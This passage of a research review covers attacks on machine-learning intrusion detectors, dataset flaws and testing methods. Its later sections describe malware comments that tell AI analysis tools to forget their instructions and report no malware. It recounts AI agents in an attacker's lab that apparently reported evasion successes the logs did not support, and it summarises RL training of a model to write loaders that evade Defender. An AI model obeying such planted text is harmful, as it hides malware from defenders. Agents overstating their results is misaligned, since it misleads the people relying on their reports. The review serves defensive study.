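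This cut 300,741 alerts to 696 on a recording of a flood from a hacking contest. The test measured alert volume and computing time, but not whether a real attack in the flood would still have stood out. An intruder could flood the queue with the same kind of alert that the real attack raises. If 1,000 such alerts arrive each second and two get through, the real one has about a 0.2% chance of being one of them. The map must also be complete, because the system cannot link steps that are missing from it.

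Combining alerts loses information even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In Illinois, Zeek summarised a scan of 200 machines as one alert without listing them, and only 52% of the later alerts identified a target. Yang and colleagues recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the security operations centre deletes after two years. An intruder could hide their interest in one machine by scanning 200.

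Better rules reduce noise at its source. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial SOC where two customers' networks had produced about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents in 390 days. A small minority of rules caused most of the alerts. An experienced analyst rewrote some of the noisiest, for example to fire only when an attack succeeded or to make exceptions for known harmless software. The new rules still detected the successful attacks in the CIC-IDS2017 recording. Over 27 days on the live network, they raised 98% fewer alerts than the originals, but the paper doesn't report whether they missed any attacks there.

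Rules that alert only when an attack succeeds miss early warnings such as the five scans before the database break-in. Teuwen and colleagues also point out that an intruder who knows a rule's exceptions may evade the rule if an exception depends on something the intruder controls. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and persist. An intruder who prompts an exception by causing a flood of false alerts may therefore benefit from it long after the flood ends.

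Automated triage tries to pick out the alerts that deserve attention. Yang and colleagues found that all three true attacks in the later period produced rare combinations of alerts, and suggest ranking machines by rarity. Three attacks are little evidence for such a ranking, and an adaptive attacker could set off rare alerts on unimportant machines. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) adds that tools that rank by statistical patterns cope poorly with intruders who use a system's own legitimate commands, because those commands look ordinary.

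*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language-model agents for triage, describes an earlier system, AACT, that learns to imitate analysts' past decisions and closes benign alerts automatically. Such a system can greatly reduce the workload, but it may learn analysts' mistakes. If an intruder triggers harmless alerts until analysts dismiss that kind on sight, those dismissals become training data, and the system may then close a real alert of the same kind before anyone sees it.

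Analysts could check a random sample of the alerts the system closes, but this works much better for repeated errors than for a single attack. If the system closed 13,800 alerts in a day and analysts reviewed 100 of them, they would have a 0.7% chance of seeing any particular alert.

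## Field reports and practitioner surveys: what real attackers can do and have done

Almost all the evasion and poisoning described so far happened in experiments, where researchers decided how much the attacker knew. Sceptics, who mostly have network detectors in mind, argue that real intruders know far too little to copy these attacks. Other evidence suggests that some criminals make up for this by practising on copies of the products they expect to meet, mostly endpoint products. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to.

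### Why an outsider would struggle

Apruzzese and colleagues model an attacker's power over five things: the training data, the set of features, the trained model, the detector's outputs, and the traffic or the features computed from it. This power can be partial, so an attacker might be able to read the training data but not add to it, know only some of the features, or get only a limited number of outputs. Judged this way, few published attacks assume conditions that an intruder would find in a real organisation. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that the amount of such research could convince defenders that learned detectors are unreliable, or lead them to spend money on unrealistic threats.

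A network detector is also one of an organisation's best-protected systems. The usual assumption in security models is that an intruder cannot get into it, because anyone who could would already have beaten the other defences. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker who could feed the detector inputs and read its outputs could try one change after another until something worked, without any clever mathematics. In their view, an attack by someone with that much access is no longer a machine-learning problem.

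elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed papers on evasion published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the conditions for reaching it. An attacker who edits features directly needs access to the feature table inside the detector, has to know which features can change, and needs up-to-date knowledge of the model. That knowledge could come from an insider, from querying the model or from indirect signs of its behaviour. An attacker who edits packets can do without access to the table but needs the same knowledge, and must also keep the packets valid, keep the attack working and deal with side effects on other features.

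Both branches are difficult for an outsider, who can see neither the detector's features nor its outputs. Each additional requirement also lowers the chance of meeting them all. If an attacker needed four things and had an independent 50% chance of getting each, they would get all four about 6% of the time.

The tree leaves three routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider fairly practical, and they find drawbacks in all of them.

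| Route | What the attacker does | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Pads packets at random, without knowing the model or seeing its answers | The padding may make the attack easier to detect, and its effect varies between models |
| Side channels | Infers the detector's behaviour from response times, dropped packets and processor use | These signs also vary with network load and hardware, and watching them takes so long that someone may notice |
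| Surrogate model | Trains an imitation of the detector on traffic captured from infected machines | The attacker needs data very like the target's, and the disguise may not transfer |

The side-channel route, from a 2025 attack by Ennaji and others, looks even weaker than elShehaby and Matrawy suggest. A detector that only reads copies of packets does not delay the originals, so an attacker can learn little about it from response times. An attacker who can read the detector's processor use has presumably already broken into it.

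Their case against surrogates is less convincing. They suggest that small changes may fail against a detector that combines several models, but in Alatawi's tests the disguises succeeded more than half the time against a combination of nine. But Alatawi edited the feature table directly, so the tests don't show what an intruder could do with packets.

elShehaby and Matrawy say little about an attacker who buys the same product as the target. They argue that organisations set up such products so differently that a copy would not tell the attacker much about the target's model.

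### Guessing instead of calculating

Many published attacks compute gradients, which show how a small change to each feature would alter the model's output. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

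The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most of the samples were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that scammers had used for decades.

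The company's system marked the same 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to people, so the pages had not got past its defences as a whole. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) therefore goes too far when it cites them as having evaded the detector and takes them as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial methods. The scammers had, however, confused a modern model without doing any mathematics.

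A 2021 contest gives some idea of how far expertise can replace calculation. Teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Lowd and Meek's search algorithm typically needed thousands of queries to disguise spam, although that was a different task. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so query counts leave out the time people spend, which an attacker also has to weigh. Every team received answers to its queries, which most network detectors don't provide.

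In another case study, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe how Facebook detects spam using several layers that mix learned models with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries, and few events ever reach the deep-learning model at the end. Because the verdict draws on several layers and does not come immediately, a spammer would struggle to work out what caused it. Getting past all these layers is much harder than fooling one model in a laboratory. Yet of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 78 covered only deep learning, and only three gave any cost in money.

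*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network detectors and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks achieve too little there to justify the resources they require.

The title of the 2023 paper claims more than its evidence can support. The conference talk acknowledges this near the end, where the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". Computing gradients is also only one way to find changes that evade a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the sceptics by describing an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker still needs a model to test the changes on, but not gradients. The sceptics have good grounds for saying that nobody has documented an intruder using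 the methods in most research papers, but this does not show that learned detectors are hard to evade.

### What practitioners have met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. But six of them described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine left the description blank or wrote too little to interpret. That leaves three cases of evasion and two of poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

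A year later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what people outside their company could do with its AI systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023).

| What outsiders can do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Obtain the model itself | 7.7% |
| Send inputs to the model | 39.5% |
| Attempt evasion with full knowledge of the model | 4.1% |
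| Attempt evasion without access to the model | 34.6% |

The figures support the sceptics on white-box attacks, but a third of the systems were open to some kind of black-box attack. Outsiders could usually send either very few queries or as many as they liked. At most 24% of respondents allowed the 9,000 or more queries that Lowd and Meek's search typically needed. Research on poisoning looks even less realistic. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it.

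Only 14% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity, so the survey provides little evidence about intrusion detectors in particular. Outsiders can rarely see a network detector's output, which probably makes it less exposed than the average system in that respect, but its training data may be easier to influence. Someone who runs a detector could truthfully answer that outsiders cannot access its training data, even if the detector retrains every night on traffic that outsiders send.

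Surveys of what practitioners fear are harder to interpret, because fear depends on knowledge as well as danger. In the 2022 survey, people who already knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that people with a background in security were more concerned, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. However, they surveyed only 12 people, and the p-values were 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for machine learning. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off, but they don't show a real difference between the two backgrounds.

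Security teams may also struggle to notice such attacks. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on machine-learning systems or respond to them. These organisations feared poisoning most. If they were typical, surveys may record few attacks partly because few people know how to look for them.

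### Practising on a copy

An attacker who cannot see how the target's detector responds may be able to buy or steal access to the same product and observe its responses privately. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products are well suited to this because a vendor sells much the same software to thousands of customers, and the software blocks programs or raises alerts that the customer can see. In 2025, SentinelOne, an EDR vendor, described attackers obtaining illicit access to EDR products.

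Suppose the office's detector in the running example is a commercial product. An intruder with a copy could feed it invented traffic and work out that it alerts at three standard deviations above the mean. The copy would not contain the office computer's mean of 100 megabytes or its standard deviation of 10, because the product learns those on site. But an intruder who controls that computer can measure both and calculate the threshold of 130 megabytes without sending any probes across the office network.

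This intruder could still be detected because of the differences in set-up that elShehaby and Matrawy point to. If the office had changed the setting to two standard deviations, someone who relied on the copy and held the total at 129 would set off an alert in the first hour. Changing a product's default settings therefore gives a defender some protection, though here the lower threshold would also produce many more false alerts.

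Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, from June 2026, describes a laboratory that an attacker built to develop ways of evading detection. One virtual machine ran Sophos' EDR product and another ran CrowdStrike's. A third had no EDR product, which lets an attacker tell whether malware fails because a product stopped it or because it doesn't work. The attacker also developed tests against Windows Defender. Several AI agents helped. One, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others, which tested tools, prepared machines and wrote documentation. The attacker told the agents to read published security research and turn it into experiments.

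The attacker built nearly 80 modules to try more than 70 techniques. At first the agents reported that most of them failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that nearly all the modules got past the EDR products. Sophos found that the laboratory's logs do not necessarily support this, and could not explain the discrepancy. The agents may have exaggerated, or the logs may be incomplete.

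Sophos also stresses that people drove the work. The attacker used AI mainly to coordinate tasks and support experiments, while the evasion came from ordinary engineering, with people reviewing the results and trying again. Regardless of the AI, the case matters to the practicality dispute mainly because the attacker, without touching a victim's computer, got the feedback that sceptics say outsiders lack.

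The vendor could also see the tests that produced this feedback. Sophos discovered the laboratory when an unfamiliar machine appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts about files in a folder named "test". An attacker who keeps the product offline would avoid this exposure but could not test against any detection that runs on the vendor's servers.

Sophos links the laboratory to known ransomware and data-theft operations, so it is more than a hobby project. But Sophos does not describe a victim whose EDR product missed malware developed there, and one laboratory does not show how common such laboratories are. In a review of a year's casework up to June 2026, Sophos confirmed hostile use of AI in 34 of the 86 cases that its analysts had tagged as involving AI. It added this case from a separate investigation. The review would not have included a laboratory whose owner used no AI.

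### Training a model against Microsoft Defender

An attacker with a copy of a product can also automate practising against it. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model learned by trial and error to write loaders that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. Loaders are small programs that start another, malicious program.

Outflank trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 53,000 examples. Most were solutions to programming puzzles, and about 12% were loaders written by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. Outflank removed the few loaders that evaded Defender so that the small model could not memorise them.

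The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the model's attempts and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attempt earned points for having the right format, then for compiling, then for working on a machine without security software. Only working loaders were then tested on a machine running Defender, where they lost points for each alert according to its severity. Without the earlier steps, a model might earn the points for evasion by writing harmless programs.

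The two stages took 13 and 56 hours on eight H100 processors, or 552 processor-hours in total. At a rental price of $2.45 per processor-hour, that comes to about $1,350, excluding the virtual machines that tested the loaders and the time spent building the test system.

Slightly more than 8% of the finished model's attempts worked and raised no alert. The model did better than the larger general-purpose models in the comparison, including DeepSeek R1, which is about 100 times its size. Newer models have long since replaced the other leading ones in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

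An 8% success rate is more useful to an attacker who can test loaders against a copy of Defender, because they can generate many and keep one that works. An attacker without a copy has to choose one untested and will probably set off an alert. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, eight attempts would produce at least one success 49% of the time, and 28 attempts would do so 90% of the time. The true figures are probably lower because one model's attempts resemble each other, but Outflank found that generating eight attempts improved the results substantially.

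The experiment has other limits. A loader is only the start of an intrusion, and Defender might still notice what the launched program does. Microsoft can also update Defender after the test. Outflank measured alerts from the whole product, so the results do not show whether a learned model or a hand-written rule raised them. But testing the whole product answers one of the sceptics' complaints, that researchers too often attack a model in isolation.

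Outflank sells evasion tools to security testers, so it benefits from impressive results, though it also released the model for others to try. It argues that someone could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product. That seems plausible, since none of the training data came from Outflank's own loaders. The person would still need to know how to build a reliable test system, which looks like the harder part.

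### Malware with messages for AI tools

Some attackers now target the AI tools that analyse malware. Such a tool may extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does. If the text contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 such samples for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. They belong to four malware families and date from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest gives an attacker remote control of the computer, but it contains a comment telling AI tools that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The comment does nothing when the program runs, so its only possible purpose is to mislead a reader. Over the following 15 months, Talos found it word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

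The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, but the rate for any particular tool may be very different. In Apurba and colleagues' experiment on a detector that looks up past traffic, hidden instructions had little effect once the model also received clean entries. A tool that combines the text of a file with other evidence might be similarly hard to mislead.

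In an earlier case, reported in TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, the security company Check Point found a file containing a command for the AI to forget its instructions and answer that it had detected no malware. Check Point tried the file on an analysis system, and the command did not work.

Even a low success rate may be worthwhile to attackers, because adding a comment takes almost no effort. But the comment can also reveal that the file is malicious. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable for a model to act on it, so defenders can always search for it, and that legitimate software rarely contains text telling an AI tool to look elsewhere. Detection would be harder if attackers varied the wording or disguised the instruction as ordinary documentation. Fetterman recommends building tools that always treat text inside a file as evidence and never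 as an instruction.

The 84 samples show that several attackers expect a language model to read their malware. Talos searched specifically for files with such text, so the samples do not show how common the tactic is.

Defenders also expect attacks on their models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations about the risks of using language models. The researchers had deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning off their list of risks, but many participants raised them anyway. One thought the danger was high only for models open to the public. Another objected that a model on the organisation's own servers is still a target, and asked for instructions for responding to such an attack. Participants mostly cited demonstrations rather than attacks on their own centres.

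Participants worried most that analysts would come to rely on the models too much. One manager described how people skip reviewing a model's answer once because it is easier, then keep skipping it, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. This habit would make a misleading comment much more dangerous, because a comment that fools the model a third of the time may achieve little when an analyst checks every verdict but lets a third of the files through when nobody does.

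### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Documented poisoning of real systems is much rarer than documented evasion. Two respondents to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues reported poisoning. One wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described workers at a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either delayed the work or sabotaged it. Their job gave these workers the access that label-flipping experiments assume. Neither respondent said the system was an intrusion detector.

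The closest case to a poisoned detector was an accident. A respondent reported that one family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter and said nobody had attacked the model. An attacker who knew about such a filter could release many similar files on purpose. Another respondent had seen poisoning during a penetration test, presumably by attackers the organisation had hired.

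Kakkad and colleagues describe a better-known example from outside security. Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful ones itself. A detector that retrains on whatever traffic arrives has the same weakness, but the chatbot's users could see at once whether they were succeeding, while someone poisoning a network detector would usually have to wait and find out by attacking.

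None of these reports identifies an intruder who deliberately poisoned a working intrusion detector. Such attacks may be rare because gradual poisoning takes so long that an intruder could often steal the data slowly instead. Or defenders may not recognise poisoning, because a poisoned detector raises fewer alerts about the attacker and staff may attribute any decline in its performance to concept drift.

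### What goes unreported

Successful evasions tend to go unreported. Suppose 100 intruders disguise their attacks and 50 get past the detector. The detector catches the other 50, and other evidence later reveals 10 of those it missed. The known cases would then be 60 disguised attacks, 10 of which evaded the detector, giving an apparent success rate of 17% instead of 50%. The incident reports from the SOC in Illinois have the same gap, because they cover only attacks that somebody eventually found.

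Investigators who discover an evasion may still not learn how the attacker devised it. They recover packets or a program but not the calculations behind it, and traffic slowed by an algorithm can look just like traffic slowed by a person's guesswork. The absence of gradient attacks from the AI Incident Database is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them. Sophos learned so much about its attacker's methods only because it found the attacker's laboratory.

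Companies also choose which cases to publish. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes seven versions of a ransomware program that appeared within six days. It adds that the company's own products classified all seven as malware and raised an alert for every one that ran. This may well be true, but a vendor has little reason to write a report about versions its products missed. Unit 42 also infers from the speed of development that the ransomware's creators probably used AI, which is a reasonable guess but not direct evidence.

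Sellers of attack tools have the opposite incentive, to publish successful evasions and keep quiet about failures. Averaging the two kinds of report would not give a true success rate, because nobody knows how many cases either side has left out. Commissioned attacks can avoid part of this problem, because the testers know every attack they launched and can count the ones the defenders never saw.

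## Audits of datasets and test methods: what a static test can and cannot show

Most published scores for intrusion detectors come from recordings, because live attacks are expensive and companies rarely share the results. Suppose someone tests the office detector on recorded thefts during which the computer's hourly total averaged 200 megabytes, with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold of 130 is 3.5 standard deviations below that average, so the detector catches 99.98% of the recorded thefts, but it never catches an intruder who keeps the total at 129.

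The first figure is an estimate of this probability:

P(total above 130 | total drawn at random from the recorded thefts)

The size of each theft in the recording is fixed before the test begins, whereas an adaptive attacker chooses the size after learning the threshold. Adding more recorded thefts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to intruders who do not adapt to the detector.

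The weaker detector can even get the better static score. The table compares two thresholds on test data in which one hour in 100 contains a theft.

| | Alert above 130 MB | Alert above 150 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded thefts caught | 99.98% | 99.4% |
| False alerts on 1,000 computers | about 32 a day | about one every five months |
| F1-score | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| Fastest theft of 1,000 MB that cannot set off an alert | 35 hours | 21 hours |

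A researcher who picked the threshold by F1-score would choose 150, which lets an adaptive attacker finish 14 hours sooner.

There is nothing wrong with this imaginary recording. Many real ones also contain errors, which distort the score even for attackers who never adapt.

### Errors in the recordings

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the US defence research agency DARPA created the first public datasets for comparing network detectors, dated 1998 to 2000. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) notes that the datasets' background traffic lacks damaged or unusual packets, which real networks produce all the time. A detector trained on this data may do well on the recorded traffic, where only the attacks look odd, and then raise constant false alarms on a live network. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists critiques of the data from as early as 2000, but researchers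 kept using two popular derivatives, KDD Cup and NSL-KDD.

Several of the poisoning experiments used CICIDS2017, a dataset of more than 2.8 million flow records that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity designed to avoid the problems of older datasets. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw packets and found a mistake in the program that converts them into flow records. A TCP connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the program closed the record after the first signal. It then put the last few packets into a separate record with the same label as the rest of the connection. These leftover records, which carry no sign of an attack, make up 25.9% of the dataset.

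The labels were unreliable too. The dataset's makers labelled a record as an attack if it passed between the attacking and attacked machines during a set period, whatever it contained. Two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach the botnet's controller failed but were still labelled as botnet traffic. One flooding tool asked the server to close each connection instead of keeping it open, so its attack could not work as intended.

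Engelen and colleagues repaired the conversion program, relabelled attacks that sent no data as attempted attacks, and retrained a random forest. The forest's overall F1-score stayed at 0.99, but its score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise refused connections instead of botnet activity. This barely affected the overall score because botnet records made up less than 0.1% of the data.

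Part of the improvement comes from a change in what was measured, since the new test counted attempts as benign. An analyst would want to know about a computer that keeps trying to reach a botnet's controller, even if the controller refuses the connection. The paper's count of 447,362 attempts also looks wrong, because the attack classes lost only 9,103 records at that step, and 447,362 is exactly the number of benign records that the earlier repair removed.

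Engelen and colleagues found that the conversion error persisted in the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). The error is another reason for caution about elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining experiment, which used the 2018 data.

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) audited seven popular datasets by grouping similar records and tracing examples back to the packets. They found problems in all seven, including attacks that could not succeed because the testers had launched them against closed ports. In one dataset, Bot-IoT, only 0.00013% of the traffic is benign, which reverses the usual base-rate problem, and a detector that flagged everything would be 99.9999% accurate.

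They also read 38 papers that relied on these datasets, mostly from leading conferences. Only a few showed any sign that the researchers had looked at the raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the recorded attacks had failed.

### Shortcuts

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that separates the classes in one dataset but has little to do with the attack. To look for shortcuts, Flood and colleagues trained random forests, each on a single feature. For 38 of the 65 attack classes for which they report a score, one feature was enough to reach an F1-score of at least 0.95.

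In the dataset UNSW-NB15, for example, the protocol and the time-to-live value were enough to separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that starts at different values on different operating systems. The attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from those that received benign traffic, so a model could learn to recognise operating systems instead of attacks.

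Shortcuts in a dataset can make complicated models look necessary. LUCID, a neural network for detecting flooding attacks, reads ten features from each of the first ten packets of an exchange. Flood and colleagues gave a random forest only three totals, and both models reached 99.7% accuracy on CICIDS2017. The shortcut was that all the floods in that dataset hit the same web page, so nearly all the server's replies were the same size.

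*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) also compares a simple rule with Kitsune, the detector that Han and colleagues later disguised traffic from. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet. The rule uses only the number of packets in the last ten seconds, and flags windows that are unusually busy or quiet compared with clean traffic. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets in a recording of a botnet infection, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. Arp and colleagues don't recommend the rule for real networks. The infection was far too conspicuous in the recording, where all benign activity seemed to stop as soon as the attack began.

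Shortcuts in a dataset can also inflate the results of evasion studies. Flood and colleagues compared a published white-box attack on UNSW-NB15 with a crude one that switched every malicious record to another protocol and copied the time-to-live values of benign traffic. The crude attack evaded every model it was tried on. The published one succeeded 79% of the time when transferred between neural networks and 17% against a decision tree. Many real attacks would stop working if their protocol were switched, but the original study's rules allowed the change. A high evasion rate on this dataset is therefore a poor measure of how good an attack is.

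Finding a shortcut inside a neural network or a large forest takes more work. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate the model. Trustee repeatedly samples the data, fits a tree to the model's predictions and adds extra copies of the cases the tree got wrong. It keeps the tree whose predictions match the model's most often and cuts all but the few branches that handle the most records. A network expert then reads the remaining branches.

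One of the models Jacobs and colleagues examined distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic almost perfectly. A decision tree with three tests, each reading one byte near the start of the file, reproduced all its decisions. About 90% of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had, so the same position held different information in the two classes. When the researchers altered those three bytes, the model did just as well by using other shortcuts. Its average F1-score fell from 0.955 to 0.398 only after they altered the first 128 of its 784 input bytes.

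Deleting a known shortcut may therefore achieve nothing. Another model read packets bit by bit, as 4,480 features, and relied heavily on the time-to-live field to recognise the attacks in CICIDS2017. Jacobs and colleagues removed that field and then other important ones until only the TCP options remained. The retrained model still had an F1-score of 0.990.

### Other attacks, other networks

A model that relies on shortcuts may fail when any detail of the traffic changes. Jacobs and colleagues tested this with Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal part of its memory. A random forest trained on CICIDS2017 scored perfectly on this class, but the test set contained only three Heartbleed records. In the dataset, the attacker kept one connection open between requests. When the researchers launched 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each success, the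 forest missed all of them.

The result also shows a limit of Trustee. According to its tree, the forest recognised Heartbleed by the size of the largest reply. The new attacks produced replies of about the same size, so the forest must also have depended on something else, probably the long gaps in the original connections. Closing a connection is ordinary behaviour, so this was hardly evasion.

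Flood and colleagues found a similar failure between two datasets from the same institute. In the 2018 dataset, one feature of the opening packets identified a flooding tool called Hulk almost perfectly. The 2017 dataset includes the same tool and feature, but their one-feature forest detected none of its Hulk records. Two test networks run by the same people are presumably more similar to each other than to the network of a bank or hospital. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, a paper on the programs that produce flow records, cites a review that found most datasets limited to particular settings, such as academic networks.

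Mixing sources can create the same problem inside a single dataset. In a study of Android apps by Arp and colleagues, a classifier caught 96% of malware when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, but 85% when both came from Google's. One of its most useful clues had been the address of Google's store. If an organisation combines its own benign traffic with attack recordings from outside, the model may likewise learn to tell the two networks apart.

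Learned detectors are attractive mainly because they might catch new attacks, and poor data can make them seem to do so. One published method learned to recognise a class of attack from only 100 examples, after training on eight other classes in UNSW-NB15, and did six percentage points better than a plain neural network. Flood and colleagues found that the "new" class overlapped heavily with the old ones. After they removed the overlapping records and the suspicious features, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points, and with longer training the plain network outperformed the published method.

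A method can keep high scores on some attacks after its test data are corrected. Flood and colleagues also reran CADE, which detects concept drift, after removing the timestamps, which revealed when the testers ran each attack. They describe its performance as severely degraded in every set-up except the original. But with corrected labels and no timestamps, CADE still scored above 0.99 on two of the three unseen attacks and failed completely on the third.

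Researchers have long known that results from a test network may not carry over to real networks. Arp and colleagues credit Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) with pointing out unrealistic baselines and a "semantic gap" in anomaly detection, and cite it on the diversity of real traffic. That diversity also makes it hard for a threshold to give the same balance of detections and false alarms on a live network as it did in a test. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences, four of them on network intrusion detection. Of the 30, 90% at least partly relied on unrepresentative data, and 73% let the model learn from information it would not have in practice, such as future traffic.

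### A perfect recording still has no opponent

Better data would fix these errors. Suppose the organisation records every theft from its 1,000 computers for a year and labels each one correctly. Most of the recorded thefts are at 129, because the intruders had learned to stay under the threshold of 130. The organisation tries a new threshold of 128 on the recording and catches every one of them.

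The next intruder who learns the new threshold keeps the total at 127 and takes 38 hours instead of 35 to steal 1,000 megabytes. False alerts rise from 32 a day to 61. The recording was accurate and included adaptive attackers, but they had adapted to the old detector.

A test set with precomputed adversarial examples has the same weakness. These examples are attacks altered until they fool a particular model. If a new defence catches them, the test shows that they no longer work, but not how hard it would be to make new ones. Alatawi's test of adversarial training had this limit. An adaptive test would give the attacker the finished defence and let them make new examples against it.

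More than half of the papers that Arp and colleagues examined failed, at least partly, to consider attacks on the learning system itself. They recommend assuming an adaptive adversary in most cases and regard testing against one as mandatory in security research. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, likewise found that research on network detectors had only partly addressed adaptive attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy observe that the great majority of attack studies also treat the defender's model as fixed.

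### What fixed recordings do well

Recordings are still useful. Two teams that test on the same recording can compare their detectors directly, at little cost and without putting a real network at risk. Real traffic contains private information, and nobody can be sure which parts are malicious, so a synthetic recording may be all that researchers can share. Flood and colleagues, after listing all those faults, still say the community should be grateful for the datasets.

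Recordings are also the best way to notice that an update has broken a detector. Suppose a detector normally misses two of 10,000 recorded attacks but misses 300 after a software update. Rerunning the test would reveal the problem within minutes. In a test with 20 live attacks, a detector that misses 3% of attacks would still have a 54% chance of catching all 20.

A poor score is usually more informative to the defender than a good one, because a detector that misses undisguised, recorded attacks is unlikely to do better against an attacker who is trying to hide. The exception is when faulty data causes the poor score, as with the botnet records in CICIDS2017, where the low score should have prompted someone to check the labels.

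Recorded traffic can measure a detector's false alarms better than its ability to detect attacks, if the benign traffic comes from the network where the detector will run. Employees who send large files are not trying to get past the detector, so last month's traffic is a reasonable guide to next month's false alarms unless normal work changes or an intruder sets off alerts on purpose.

Researchers can compare results only if they use the same version of the data. Flood and colleagues warn that when researchers each fix the faults they happen to find, they end up testing on different datasets with the same name. Reporting results on both the original dataset and a published corrected version helps.

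### A test with an opponent

A fuller test would first test the detector on recorded data and then against an attacker. The table draws on recommendations by Arp and colleagues and by Flood and colleagues, and on gaps in the experiments described so far.

| Stage | What the testers do | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Train and set the threshold on earlier traffic, then test on later traffic and on a second network | Detection for each kind of attack, and false alerts a day |
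| Attacker's budget | Write down beforehand what the attacker knows, how many probes they may send and how many alerts they may cause | The budget itself |
| Evasion | Let the attacker study the finished detector and send altered traffic over a real network | Damage done before the first alert |
| Poisoning | Send traffic to the network and let the usual process decide what enters the training data | The evasion result again after each retraining |
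| Load | Launch intrusions while the detector handles traffic that is slow to process | Intrusions missed, as well as packets dropped |
| Analysts | Put the resulting alerts in the normal queue without marking them as tests | Time until someone takes the right action |
| Live trials | Repeat the attacks on the running product over days or weeks | The range of results, as well as the average |

Time order matters because a random split puts near-identical records from one attack in both training and test data. But on datasets like CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where each attack took place in a short period, splitting by time can leave some kinds of attack out of the training data. Such a split fairly tests whether the detector recognises new attacks but not whether it recognises known ones, so the testers have to say which they mean to measure.

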